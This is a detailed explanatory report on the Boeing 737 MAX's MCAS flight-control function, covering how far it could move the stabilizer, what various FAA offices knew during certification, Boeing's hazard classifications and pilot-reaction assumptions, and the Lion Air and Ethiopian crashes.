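# Did the FAA know how far MCAS could move the 737 MAX's stabilizer? The evidence and the role of delegated certification

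## What is MCAS, and what is the dispute about?

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a function in the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in May 2017. It moves part of the tail to push the aircraft's nose down, without a command from the pilots. Its original version played a central part in two crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the design in March 2017, grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. It lifted the order in November 2020, after Boeing rewrote the software.

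During development, Boeing increased the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. After the crashes, FAA engineers said they had known only the lower figure. Boeing responded that the FAA had considered the final design. Who was right depends on who counts as "the FAA" and on which facts about MCAS are in question.

### The tail, and what MCAS did to it

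The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the back of an airliner. Hinged surfaces along its rear edge, called elevators, raise or lower the nose when a pilot pulls or pushes the control column. On the 737 the whole stabilizer also swivels by a few degrees. Pilots use this slower movement to trim the aircraft, which means setting the stabilizer at the angle where the nose stays put without steady pressure on the column. Thumb switches on the control wheel move the stabilizer electrically, and a pair of cutout switches between the pilots turns off the electric drive. Because the stabilizer is much larger than the elevators, it can overpower them if it is far enough out of trim, and the nose may not rise even when a pilot pulls the column all the way back.

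The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing gives more lift as the angle grows, until the airflow breaks away and the wing stalls. A vane on each side of the 737's fuselage measures this angle.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG), and had to mount them higher and farther forward. According to the *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020), the new engines made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow in a few conditions that airliners seldom enter, such as the approach to a stall or a hard, tight turn. To correct this, Boeing added MCAS to the speed trim system, which on the NG already moved the stabilizer to compensate for changes in airspeed. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at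 0.27 degrees per second, so a full 2.5-degree movement took a little over nine seconds. The pilot then had to pull harder to hold the same attitude, which made the column feel heavier, as the regulations require. Once the angle of attack fell again, MCAS reversed the movement.

Press accounts often describe MCAS as an anti-stall device, while the FAA says its purpose is to adjust the feel of the control column. An international panel that the FAA convened could not rule out that MCAS and related functions also served as stall protection (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*). The distinction matters because FAA guidance does not accept a stall identification system that a single failure can set off, and a single failure could set off MCAS.

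That weakness arose because MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes. If that vane gave a falsely high value, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight. A pilot could stop the movement with the thumb switches, but MCAS reset when the pilot released them. If the false reading persisted five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer by another increment from wherever it then was.

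Both accident flights followed this pattern, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished vane to a Lion Air 737 MAX; an earlier repair had left it miscalibrated. MCAS activated on the next flight, to Jakarta. A third pilot in the cockpit talked the crew through using the cutout switches and they landed safely, but the captain left that step out of the maintenance log. On 29 October a new crew took off from Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft fell into the Java Sea about twelve minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to give false readings just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated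 four times in about six minutes, and all 157 people on board died. Maintenance errors and the crews' responses also contributed, but Boeing had left MCAS out of both crews' manuals.

### Approving an aircraft by its changes

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design as meeting the airworthiness rules. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can sometimes apply for an amended type certificate, which extends the old approval to the new version. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth derivative of that design. Boeing applied for the MAX's amended certificate in 2012 and received it on 8 March 2017.

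The Changed Product Rule governs how much of a derivative aircraft the FAA re-examines. In principle, changed parts and the parts affected by the change must meet the rules in force on the date of application. Unaffected parts can stay under the rules that applied to the earlier version. A manufacturer can also ask to use the older rules if a change is not significant, or if the newer rule would be impractical or add little to safety. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and found that nobody at the FAA had doubted that the MAX qualified as a derivative.

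The panel also found a gap in the review's scope, which covered only the "change and areas affected by the change". Boeing carried the angle-of-attack sensing system over from the NG unaltered, and none of the changes on the MAX affected it, so it fell outside that scope. But with MCAS, a false reading from one vane could now move the stabilizer. The panel recommended widening the review to include areas that *affect* a change. A review that concentrates on differences also relies heavily on the manufacturer's account of what is different, which is why so much of the argument over MCAS concerns what Boeing told the FAA and which FAA offices heard it.

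### Three groups inside the FAA

Boeing sent its certification documents to engineers at the FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office (BASOO). These engineers checked whether some parts of the design met the rules, and supervised the Boeing employees who approved much of the rest on the FAA's behalf, a practice called delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 people in the office, 24 of them engineers, supervising a Boeing organisation of roughly 1,500. The office covered five Boeing models with two technical staff per model, some of them new to airworthiness work.

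The FAA's flight-test pilots and engineers learn about an aircraft differently, by checking its handling in the air. They therefore encounter the design as it flies, including changes not yet in the paperwork. Boeing strengthened MCAS midway through its flight-test programme, so they were closer to the change than anyone else at the agency.

The Aircraft Evaluation Group, working through a panel called the Flight Standardization Board, decided what training an NG pilot needed before flying the MAX. To do this, it had to know how a system could affect a crew when something went wrong, and it relied on others for that information. The international panel said that certification pilots may not fully understand airline operations, and that pilots who evaluate operations may not fully understand certification. It judged that information about MCAS had reached "disconnected groups" in fragments,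 which made it hard for any of them to see the system's implications.

### The dispute becomes public

About a week after the Ethiopian crash, the Seattle Times published Dominic Gates's investigation, *How FAA delegated a pivotal 737 safety analysis to Boeing* (Gates, 2019). Its sources included current and former engineers who had worked on the MAX's safety analysis or knew the document. The analysis, which Boeing had supplied to the FAA, gave 0.6 degrees as the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, but a bulletin Boeing sent airlines after the Lion Air crash put the limit at 2.5 degrees. One FAA engineer who had worked from the analysis told Gates that "none of the engineers were aware of a higher limit." Another said that the FAA and foreign regulators had believed the aircraft was built to the 0.6 limit.

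Boeing replied that the FAA had "considered the final configuration and operating parameters of MCAS" and found that it met all the requirements. Boeing also said the story contained "significant mischaracterizations" but did not list them. The FAA said it had followed its standard process.

Gates's sources spoke anonymously to protect their jobs, and his story rests on their word and on details of the safety analysis that the newspaper confirmed. The engineer who said "none" could speak for colleagues on the technical evaluation team, but hardly for the whole agency. Boeing's reply refers only to "the FAA", which could mean anyone there. Both statements could therefore be true, and the Transportation Department's Inspector General later found something close to that. According to the Los Angeles Times (2020), in *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, the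 Inspector General established that flight-test personnel knew of the increase, while key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. Insurance Journal (2020) quoted the Inspector General as describing a "varied understanding" of the final design among FAA offices.

### What there was to know

The word "knew" covers three separate things here, and people on both sides have slid between them.

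Hardly anyone disputes that some FAA officials knew MCAS existed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS". But officials who knew of the function, or had even read a description of it that included the 0.6-degree figure, would have thought its effect was fairly mild.

An official might also have known that the limit per activation had grown, which Gates's sources denied knowing. The increase mattered to their work because the severity of a false activation depends on how far the tail moves before the crew steps in.

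The dispute is also about whether the FAA knew that repeated activations could drive the stabilizer to the end of its travel. Gates reported that the stabilizer could move a little under five degrees nose-down. Two full activations of 2.5 degrees, with almost no correction between them, would reach that limit. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight controls engineer, told him that because MCAS reset after each use, "it effectively has unlimited authority".

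Someone who had heard "2.5 degrees" could easily have taken it for a limit on MCAS's total movement of the stabilizer, when it was only the size of one step. An engineer who had the old 0.6-degree figure and knew that MCAS reset could have worked out that eight or so uncorrected steps would move the stabilizer to the same place as repeated 2.5-degree steps. So even if the engineers knew nothing of the higher limit, that does not by itself explain why nobody at the FAA raised the alarm about repetition.

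Boeing had considered repeated activations and dismissed the concern. According to the international panel's reconstruction, Boeing reasoned that the crew would trim the aircraft back after each activation, so several false activations would be no worse than one. An FAA reviewer who knew about the resets might have accepted that argument. After the crashes, the FAA listed the repeated commands and the total movement they produced as safety items for Boeing to fix, separate from the reliance on a single vane. The FAA said that multiple commands left the stabilizer so far out of trim that the crew could not counter it with the elevators alone.

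### Who investigated

Four inquiries supply most of the evidence on who knew what, and they were built for different purposes.

The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), led by Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board. Its 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, including those of the European Union, China, Canada and Indonesia, where the first crash took place. The FAA's members had taken no part in certifying the MAX. The team spent two weeks on Boeing's compliance documents and reported in October 2019. Its report is the best guide to what the paperwork contained, but it is much weaker on what people heard in meetings, because the team never saw the contents of any briefings on MCAS that FAA staff may have received.

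The Transportation Department's internal watchdog, the Inspector General, has more evidence on this, because his staff questioned FAA officials about what they had been told. Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao ordered the audit on 19 March 2019. In a memo, she asked the Inspector General, Calvin Scovel, for an "objective and detailed factual history" of the certification, as the Flight Safety Foundation (2019) reported in *DOT Orders Audit of Boeing 737 MAX 8 Certification*. The Office of Inspector General's first report, Department of Transportation OIG (2020), was a timeline without recommendations. A second report, on weaknesses in the FAA's certification and delegation processes, followed in February 2021.

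Chao also created a Special Committee in the spring of 2019. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) names its co-chairs as Darren McDew, a retired Air Force general, and Lee Moak, a former president of the Air Line Pilots Association. The committee reported in January 2020. The Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) shows that the committee's mandate was the FAA's certification process in general, so the report contains less information about which officials knew what about MCAS.

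The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure ran the longest of the early inquiries, which lasted 18 months under its chairman, Peter DeFazio, and the chairman of its aviation subcommittee, Rick Larsen. Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others gave the committee roughly 600,000 pages of records, and it held about two dozen official interviews. The majority (Democratic) staff wrote the report as an indictment. Published in September 2020, it accuses the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight" and attributes that to regulatory capture. The committee also put interview transcripts and many of the underlying documents online, and these are better evidence of what the FAA knew than the staff's characterizations.

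## How far could MCAS move the stabilizer?

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each MCAS activation. By activating repeatedly, MCAS could move the stabilizer to the mechanical end of its travel, because the software did not keep track of the total movement.

### One activation, step by step

MCAS was a control law, a rule that flight software uses to turn sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. It activated when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off, and the angle of attack passed a threshold. According to the FAA's 2020 review, that threshold varied with Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. How far the stabilizer then moved depended on both the angle of attack and the Mach number.

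MCAS moved the stabilizer by as much as 2.5 degrees in slow flight, but only a little in fast flight. The force a tail produces for each degree of deflection grows roughly with the square of the speed, so at half the speed it needs about four times the angle to produce the same force.

If the angle of attack really was high, it fell when the manoeuvre ended, and MCAS then moved the stabilizer back to where it had started.

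Using the thumb switches changed this sequence, because releasing them reset MCAS and allowed another full activation if the sensor reading was still high. According to the FAA, a trim command "of any duration" had this effect. With a sensor stuck on a high value, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer only once, by at most 2.5 degrees, if the pilot never touched the switches, but even a brief tap would have led to another movement. It is natural for a pilot to trim back a little and let go to see what happens, and doing so set up the next activation.

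The cutout switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer, but they also disabled the thumb switches, so the crew had to move the stabilizer by hand, using the wheel beside each pilot's knee.

### Pulling back on the column

On earlier 737s, a pilot could also stop the stabilizer without thinking, by moving the control column against the automatic trim. Switches at the base of the column then cut off the trim, so pulling back stopped nose-down trim and pushing forward stopped nose-up trim.

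Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS, because the signal that engaged MCAS also bypassed the aft column cutout switch, which responds to a pull. The design all but required this bypass, since MCAS was meant to make the column heavier while a pilot was pulling it and the switch would otherwise have disabled it in that manoeuvre. The same signal set the trim motor to the rate that the older speed trim system used with the flaps down, so MCAS also moved the stabilizer faster than a 737 crew would expect of speed trim with the flaps up.

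Peter Lemme, who had told Gates that MCAS had effectively unlimited authority, explains in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) why it mattered that MCAS bypassed the column switch. Boeing had relied on that switch since the 707. If the stabilizer ran away, the pilot would instinctively pull back on the column, which would stop the motor before the stabilizer got far enough out of trim to overpower the elevator. On the MAX, the pilot had to pull and also use the thumb switches within the three seconds that Boeing allowed for a reaction.

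Lemme writes that Boeing's analysis assumed the column switch would keep any mistrim to 0.6 units, meaning that a runaway could move the stabilizer no further than that before the pilot stopped it. This is unrelated to the 0.6 degrees that Boeing first set as the limit on an MCAS activation, although the numbers match and a unit on the 737's trim scale is about a degree.

### The redesign of March 2016

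Boeing first wanted MCAS for a narrow case, the high-speed windup turn, in which a test pilot steadily tightens a banked turn so that the load on the wings and the angle of attack rise together. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the original version activated only at both a high g-force and a high angle of attack, and it moved the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. Boeing kept its MCAS requirements in an internal document called a coordination sheet, and the July 2015 revision still gave the 0.6-degree limit.

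The MAX first flew in January 2016, and test pilots soon found that it handled poorly as it approached a stall at lower speeds. Boeing's engineers chose to extend MCAS to address the problem. The House Transportation Committee later released Boeing e-mails of 9 March 2016 about how far MCAS should move the stabilizer. On 30 March the engineers gave a presentation on stall characteristics to the 737 MAX programme's leaders at Everett, Washington, and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, approved the plan. The revision of the coordination sheet that contains the 2.5-degree limit is dated the same day.

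The increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees makes sense as engineering, because MCAS now had to produce its effect at much lower speeds, where each degree of stabilizer does less. The stabilizer's force varies with the square of airspeed, so an aircraft at half the speed needs about four times the movement for the same effect, and 2.5 is a little over four times 0.6. In the cases the engineers had in mind, the stronger MCAS would have felt to the pilot much like the weaker one.

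The trouble came in conditions they had not considered, such as just after take-off. Two days after the meeting, a manager in the stability and control group wrote that the update addressed "a special case of high altitude, flaps up stall characteristics". But the FAA's description of the certified law mentions no altitude or g-force condition. A 737 that has just raised its flaps after take-off is flying at a low Mach number, where MCAS made its largest movements. It is also flying much faster than an aircraft near a stall, so each degree of stabilizer movement produced more force than in the slow flight for which Boeing had chosen the figure. A false reading from the one vane MCAS used was enough to activate it there.

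In his cover letter to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, chairman Christopher Hart said MCAS had evolved from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. He also asked whether poor communication had contributed to the failure to examine what can go wrong when engineers adapt software written for one situation to another.

### Adding up the steps

Two full activations from neutral total 5.0 degrees, slightly more than the stabilizer's nose-down travel. At 0.27 degrees per second, each takes 9.3 seconds. If the pilot only taps the thumb switch between them, MCAS pauses for five seconds and runs again, and the stabilizer reaches its nose-down limit about 23 seconds after the first activation begins.

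With the original limit of 0.6 degrees, the stabilizer would need eight or nine steps of 2.2 seconds each. It would still move for about 18 seconds in total, because the rate is the same, but the number of five-second pauses would rise from one to seven or eight, so the sequence would take nearly a minute. The smaller step would have given a crew more time to work out what was happening and more chances to trim the error away. A few seconds on the thumb switch would have undone each step completely.

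The increase mattered, but MCAS's cumulative authority came from the way each command worked. The FAA says that every command moved the stabilizer by a set amount "regardless of the current position of the stabilizer".

Boeing's test pilots encountered the repetition ten weeks after the redesign. On 13 June 2016, according to the House Transportation Committee, a pilot flying a low-speed manoeuvre found that MCAS was countering his attempts to trim. An engineer who reviewed the flight data wrote that the function's "ratchiness" was making the aircraft oscillate and recommended a formal problem report, which one of the test pilots filed. When another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue, a colleague replied on 20 June that he did not think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". He had accurately described cumulative authority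 more than two years before the Lion Air crash. At a meeting two days after his reply, participants mostly agreed that the behaviour was not a significant concern, and the notes record "no real requirement violation".

Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not tested MCAS's full 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement at low speed in a flight simulator, or looked at repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

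### Lion Air 610

Data from the Lion Air aircraft's flight recorder are consistent with this calculation. The left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right one from the take-off run onwards, but MCAS did nothing while the flaps were out. Just under two minutes after takeoff, the flaps were fully retracted and automatic nose-down trim began. It ran for about ten seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. Lower numbers on this scale mean more nose-down trim, and the nose-down limit is close to zero.

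A few seconds later the pilots trimmed nose-up for five seconds, which brought the stabilizer back to 4.7 units and reversed 0.9 of the 2.3 units that MCAS had moved it. Meanwhile the aircraft descended at up to 3,570 feet per minute and lost about 600 feet.

The thumb switches also moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. The pilots moved it back 0.9 units in five seconds, or 0.18 a second, against 0.27 degrees a second for MCAS. At that rate, they would have had to hold the switch for about 13 seconds to undo the first activation completely. If MCAS and the pilots had moved the stabilizer by the same amounts each time, the fourth activation would have driven it to the end of its travel.

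The exchange paused there because the captain had called for the flaps to be extended again, which prevented MCAS from operating. Nothing suggests that the crew understood the connection. They raised the flaps again a few minutes into the flight, and the nose-down trim resumed. Through most of the flight's 20-odd activations, the captain trimmed back far enough to limit the total movement and keep the aircraft flying. Near the end he handed the controls to the first officer, who trimmed back in shorter bursts, and the stabilizer moved nose-down in steps until the aircraft dived.

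The stabilizer began at 6.1 units, and from there MCAS needed only three full uncorrected steps to reach the stop, far fewer than twenty. Whether the aircraft stayed in the air depended on how long a pilot held down the trim switch each time, and the crew had no description of MCAS from which to learn that.

### Why the elevator could not make up the difference

An airliner's tail normally pushes down, which balances the weight ahead of the wing and keeps the nose up. When MCAS turned the stabilizer nose-down, the tail lost some of that downward push. A pilot could restore it with the elevators.

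The elevators have a fixed range. Moving the stabilizer one degree changes the angle of the whole tail, so the pilot needs more than one degree of elevator to cancel it. Each uncorrected MCAS step therefore used up part of the elevators' range. After one step, the crew could still hold the nose level with a firm pull. Each further step required them to pull the column farther back, and once it reached its rear stop, they had no elevator travel left to counter the stabilizer.

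A crew in that position could not pull out of a dive. Yet Boeing's coordination sheet, the House committee notes, required that MCAS "not interfere with dive recovery".

Using the cutout switches at that stage froze the stabilizer where it was, and the crew then had to bring it back by turning the trim wheel by hand. Air pressing on a badly mistrimmed tail makes the wheel hard to turn, especially at high speed. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches when the stabilizer was already far out of trim, and could not move the wheel. The FAA later required Boeing to analyse and test the force needed to turn the wheel, and the revised checklist states that slowing down makes it easier to turn.

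### The tanker's MCAS, and the 2020 limits

Before the MAX, Boeing had built a version of MCAS without most of these properties for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, a derivative of the 767 airliner. On the tanker, the House Transportation Committee reports, MCAS could move the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. It took readings from at least two angle-of-attack sensors, and a pilot could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick. The design shows that engineers at the same company had thought of limiting MCAS to a single movement and giving pilots an instinctive way to stop it. It does not prove that Boeing could have copied the tanker's version onto the MAX unchanged, since the two aircraft needed the function for different handling problems.

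The redesigned MAX software that the FAA approved in November 2020 resembles the tanker's in some ways and differs in others.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified in 2017 | 737 MAX after the 2020 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest movement in one activation | Limited | 2.5 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Repeated activation | No | Yes, after each use of the thumb switches | No, until the angle of attack falls again |
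| Limit on the total | One movement | End of the stabilizer's travel | A cap that leaves the pilots enough elevator |
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One | Two |
| Pulling back stops it | Yes | No | No |

The FAA left MCAS's authority at 2.5 degrees per activation, the figure Boeing had chosen in 2016, because MCAS still had to meet the same handling rules, and focused on limiting repeated activations. In the new software, pressing the thumb switches pauses MCAS but does not reset it. When the pilot lets go, MCAS can use only what remains of its allowance for that event, so the total cannot exceed 2.5 degrees. MCAS can activate again only after the angle of attack has dropped well below the threshold and risen again. The angle must also go from low to high after the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. A vane that was already stuck on a high reading when the crew raised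 the flaps, as on both accident flights, would therefore no longer trigger MCAS.

Such a vane would also fail an earlier check. If the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the software turns off both MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight. The Lion Air vanes differed by almost four times that. If the computer detects an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS keeps using the other, and a second, undetected failure in the same flight could still cause one false stabilizer movement of at most 2.5 degrees. The FAA considers that combination of failures extremely improbable.

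Pulling back on the column still does not stop MCAS, for the same reason as before. Boeing instead added a software check that compares the stabilizer's position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a set limit, the software disables MCAS and speed trim until the aircraft lands. The reference position resets after one minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight below the threshold. Given the other changes, the FAA does not expect the limit ever to be reached. Its review does not give the limit in degrees, but defines it by a requirement that the pilots be able to hold the aircraft level with the column alone, without using the thumb switches or the cutout switches.

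## How dangerous did Boeing think an MCAS failure would be?

Boeing classified a false MCAS activation in ordinary flight as a "major" failure, two classes below the worst. A failure's class determines how much protection the design needs against it, so this classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. Boeing based it on the assumption that a pilot would notice the stabilizer's movement and correct it within about four seconds.

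### The four classes

To show that a system is safe, a manufacturer does a functional hazard assessment. It identifies the ways the system can fail and sorts the failures into four classes by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. Failures with worse effects must be rarer. The table gives the usual limit for each class, and its last column applies these limits to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

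| Class | Effect | Highest probability per flight hour | In the imaginary fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 a year |
| Major | Less control or less redundancy, or clearly more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 30 a year |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | One every three years or so |
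| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | One every 330 years or so |

Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should also not be able to cause a catastrophic failure, even if the component seldom fails. If Boeing had classified a false MCAS activation as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one vane.

### Why one vane was enough

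The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, read the parts of Boeing's safety analysis that dealt with MCAS. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classed MCAS running to its full limit by mistake as major in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres that airliners ordinarily use. Boeing classed the same failure as hazardous in steeper manoeuvres outside that range, such as the windup turn.

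Engineers usually accept a single data source for a function whose failure would be major, but want at least two if it would be hazardous. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had not rated a false MCAS activation seriously enough to require redundant features such as a second sensor. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the Transportation Department's Inspector General likewise reported that Boeing's engineers used one sensor because their analysis had not found a catastrophic risk.

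Angle-of-attack vanes stick out of the fuselage near the nose, where birds and jet bridges can hit them. The House committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of vanes that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. US airlines fly well over ten million hours a year, so that is roughly one report per million hours. Airlines do not report every fault, and not every fault produces a falsely high reading, so this is only a rough guide. Still, a rate of that order would be within the limit for a major failure but ten times the limit for a hazardous one, so the choice of class mattered a great deal.

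Boeing also rated the opposite failure, in which MCAS does nothing when the aircraft needs it. It classed this failure as minor, so its own requirements allowed it as often as once in 1,000 hours. By Boeing's ratings, a design that compared the two vanes and switched MCAS off when they disagreed would have replaced a major failure with a minor one. Boeing did not adopt this design until it rewrote the software after the crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review doubted the minor rating because the aircraft depended on MCAS to meet the handling rules.

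### Four seconds

The four-second figure comes from FAA guidance for test pilots, who must wait before correcting a malfunction in a test because they know it is coming and would otherwise react unrealistically fast. The guidance often allows one second to recognise the problem and three more to respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers had turned this test procedure into a design assumption about airline pilots. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

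The panel looked for research supporting the guidance and found none. Citing a 1968 FAA circular on autopilots, it traced the three-second reaction time back decades to a period when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Existing studies suggest slower reactions. In several FAA experiments, private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds to recognise and respond to a malfunction, and some took many minutes. A NASA study also found that working airline pilots took much longer than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event.

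The FAA required manufacturers to justify a pilot recognition time shorter than one second, but let them assume one second, even for a confusing failure, without showing that pilots were that quick.

The flight recorders from the two crashes show that MCAS completed its whole first movement before either crew trimmed against it. On the Ethiopian flight, the NTSB reports, that movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it ended, or roughly twelve seconds after it began. Pulling on the column did not stop the movement on the MAX, though Boeing could fairly say that a pull is also a reaction.

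A related rule requires an aircraft to remain controllable after three seconds of unwanted trim. Boeing demonstrated this with the stabilizer 0.6 units out of trim, the distance it moves in three seconds at the normal electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second. The panel noted that MCAS moved the stabilizer faster. It would have moved the stabilizer 0.81 degrees in three seconds.

After the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" those tests. A later Transportation Department review listed a lack of quantifiable human-factors data among the issues the FAA still had to address, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*.

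### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption more than four years before the FAA certified the MAX. The House Transportation Committee obtained an e-mail that a stability and control engineer sent to two test pilots on 1 November 2012 about recent simulator sessions. The pilots had flown windup turns in which the stabilizer began to run away. One pilot, helped by what the engineer called teamwork, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches and judged the result catastrophic.

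The engineer asked the pilots whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make crews react quickly enough for a "hazardous" classification, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" on the assumption that some pilots would not recognise the problem in time. Boeing kept the hazardous classification. The House committee found the reasoning in Boeing's MCAS coordination sheets, which gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and described the failure as hazardous "with pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork". The sheets also recorded that a reaction slower than ten seconds had been catastrophic, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding.

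Two pilots in a simulator are too few to establish how airline crews behave, but their results give no reason to call four seconds typical, since one pilot managed it and the other took more than twice as long. Both were professional test pilots who knew they were in a test. Boeing's hazardous rating depended on pilots being trained to recognise the failure, but the company later left MCAS out of the manuals.

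The sheets describe the test as a runaway that continued until the pilot reacted, which gave Boeing some reason to discount the result at first. At MCAS's rate, the stabilizer moves 2.7 degrees in ten seconds. A single MCAS activation could not have moved it nearly that far under the 0.6-degree limit in the July 2015 sheet, but the March 2016 limit of 2.5 degrees allowed almost the same movement. With the higher limit, the test came close to representing one ordinary false activation rather than an unusually bad runaway.

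The committee found the passage, almost unchanged, in six coordination sheets that Boeing issued from 2015 to 2018, the last more than a year after certification. The Inspector General's report described it as part of a revised hazard assessment made after Boeing strengthened MCAS, according to a Seattle Times account carried by The Columbian. But the 2015 sheets show that the finding was older than the redesign.

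Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, told the House committee that they had not known about the ten-second result. Teal had approved the strengthened MCAS without knowing that it used one vane or could activate repeatedly.

### What the simulator tests left out

To rate the danger of a false MCAS activation, Boeing's engineers moved the simulator's stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. The NTSB found that the engineers had not simulated the false angle-of-attack vane reading that would cause the activation, so the pilots in these tests did not experience the other effects of a false reading.

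The crews on the accident flights received many warnings. The false sensor reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The airspeed and altitude on the captain's side no longer matched those on the other side, and the crews received alerts about the mismatch. These warnings began around take-off, before the flaps came up and MCAS started to operate. None of the three crews that had a false reading, including the Lion Air crew that landed safely, went straight to the runaway stabilizer checklist when the stabilizer first moved.

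Boeing had expected pilots to recognise an MCAS failure because "continuous" nose-down trim would look like a runaway stabilizer. But MCAS paused between bursts of trim, and a crew already dealing with a shaking control column and conflicting instruments could easily miss the pattern.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the omission to earlier aircraft such as the 737 NG, which had no MCAS. Boeing carried over its assumptions about how crews handle a false angle-of-attack reading and did not formally test whether they still held with MCAS installed.

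### One chance in 1,000

For the windup turn, where Boeing had chosen the hazardous class, a failure could have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. The panel's report describes how Boeing met the figure. It multiplied the probability that MCAS would fail by the probability that the aircraft would be in that part of the flight envelope at the time, which it put at 1 in 1,000:

probability of failure × 1/1,000 ≤ 1/10,000,000

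The probability of failure can then be as high as 1 in 10,000 per flight hour, which is a thousand times the limit for a hazardous failure and ten times the usual limit for a major one. The hazardous rating therefore did not require more reliable hardware than a major rating would have. In the imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft, MCAS could activate falsely 300 times a year and still meet the hazardous limit, because only one false activation in 1,000 would be expected during a steep manoeuvre.

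The 1-in-1,000 figure comes from an FAA flight-test guide. The panel thought the FAA meant the figure to help choose which combinations of failure and flight condition test pilots should fly when judging an aircraft's handling. The panel said using it to meet numerical targets for system safety was not standard industry practice.

The multiplication also assumes that the failure and the manoeuvre are independent. The panel said that a failure's class should account for how failures and flight envelopes interact. For example, a false MCAS activation pushes the nose down, so the aircraft speeds up and can leave the normal envelope without any manoeuvre by the pilot. Both accident aircraft were in an ordinary climb when MCAS first activated.

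Boeing could not apply this discount to ordinary flight, where an aircraft spends nearly all its time. There, the analysis depended on the major rating, which in turn depended on the pilot's reaction.

### Questions from Boeing's own engineers

On 17 December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" and whether the software did any checking. The engineer was also a unit member, one of the Boeing employees who approved work on the FAA's behalf. Three months later, Boeing raised MCAS's stabilizer limit to 2.5 degrees and still had the software rely on a single AOA vane.

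The same engineer examined the June 2016 test flight on which MCAS worked against the pilot's trim. On 15 June, as his colleagues discussed the results, one asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack or Mach reading was faulty. Another engineer answered that "if they are faulty then MCAS shuts down immediately." That was wrong for the kind of fault that mattered, a vane stuck at a high but possible angle, because its reading looks valid and the software had no second reading to compare it with.

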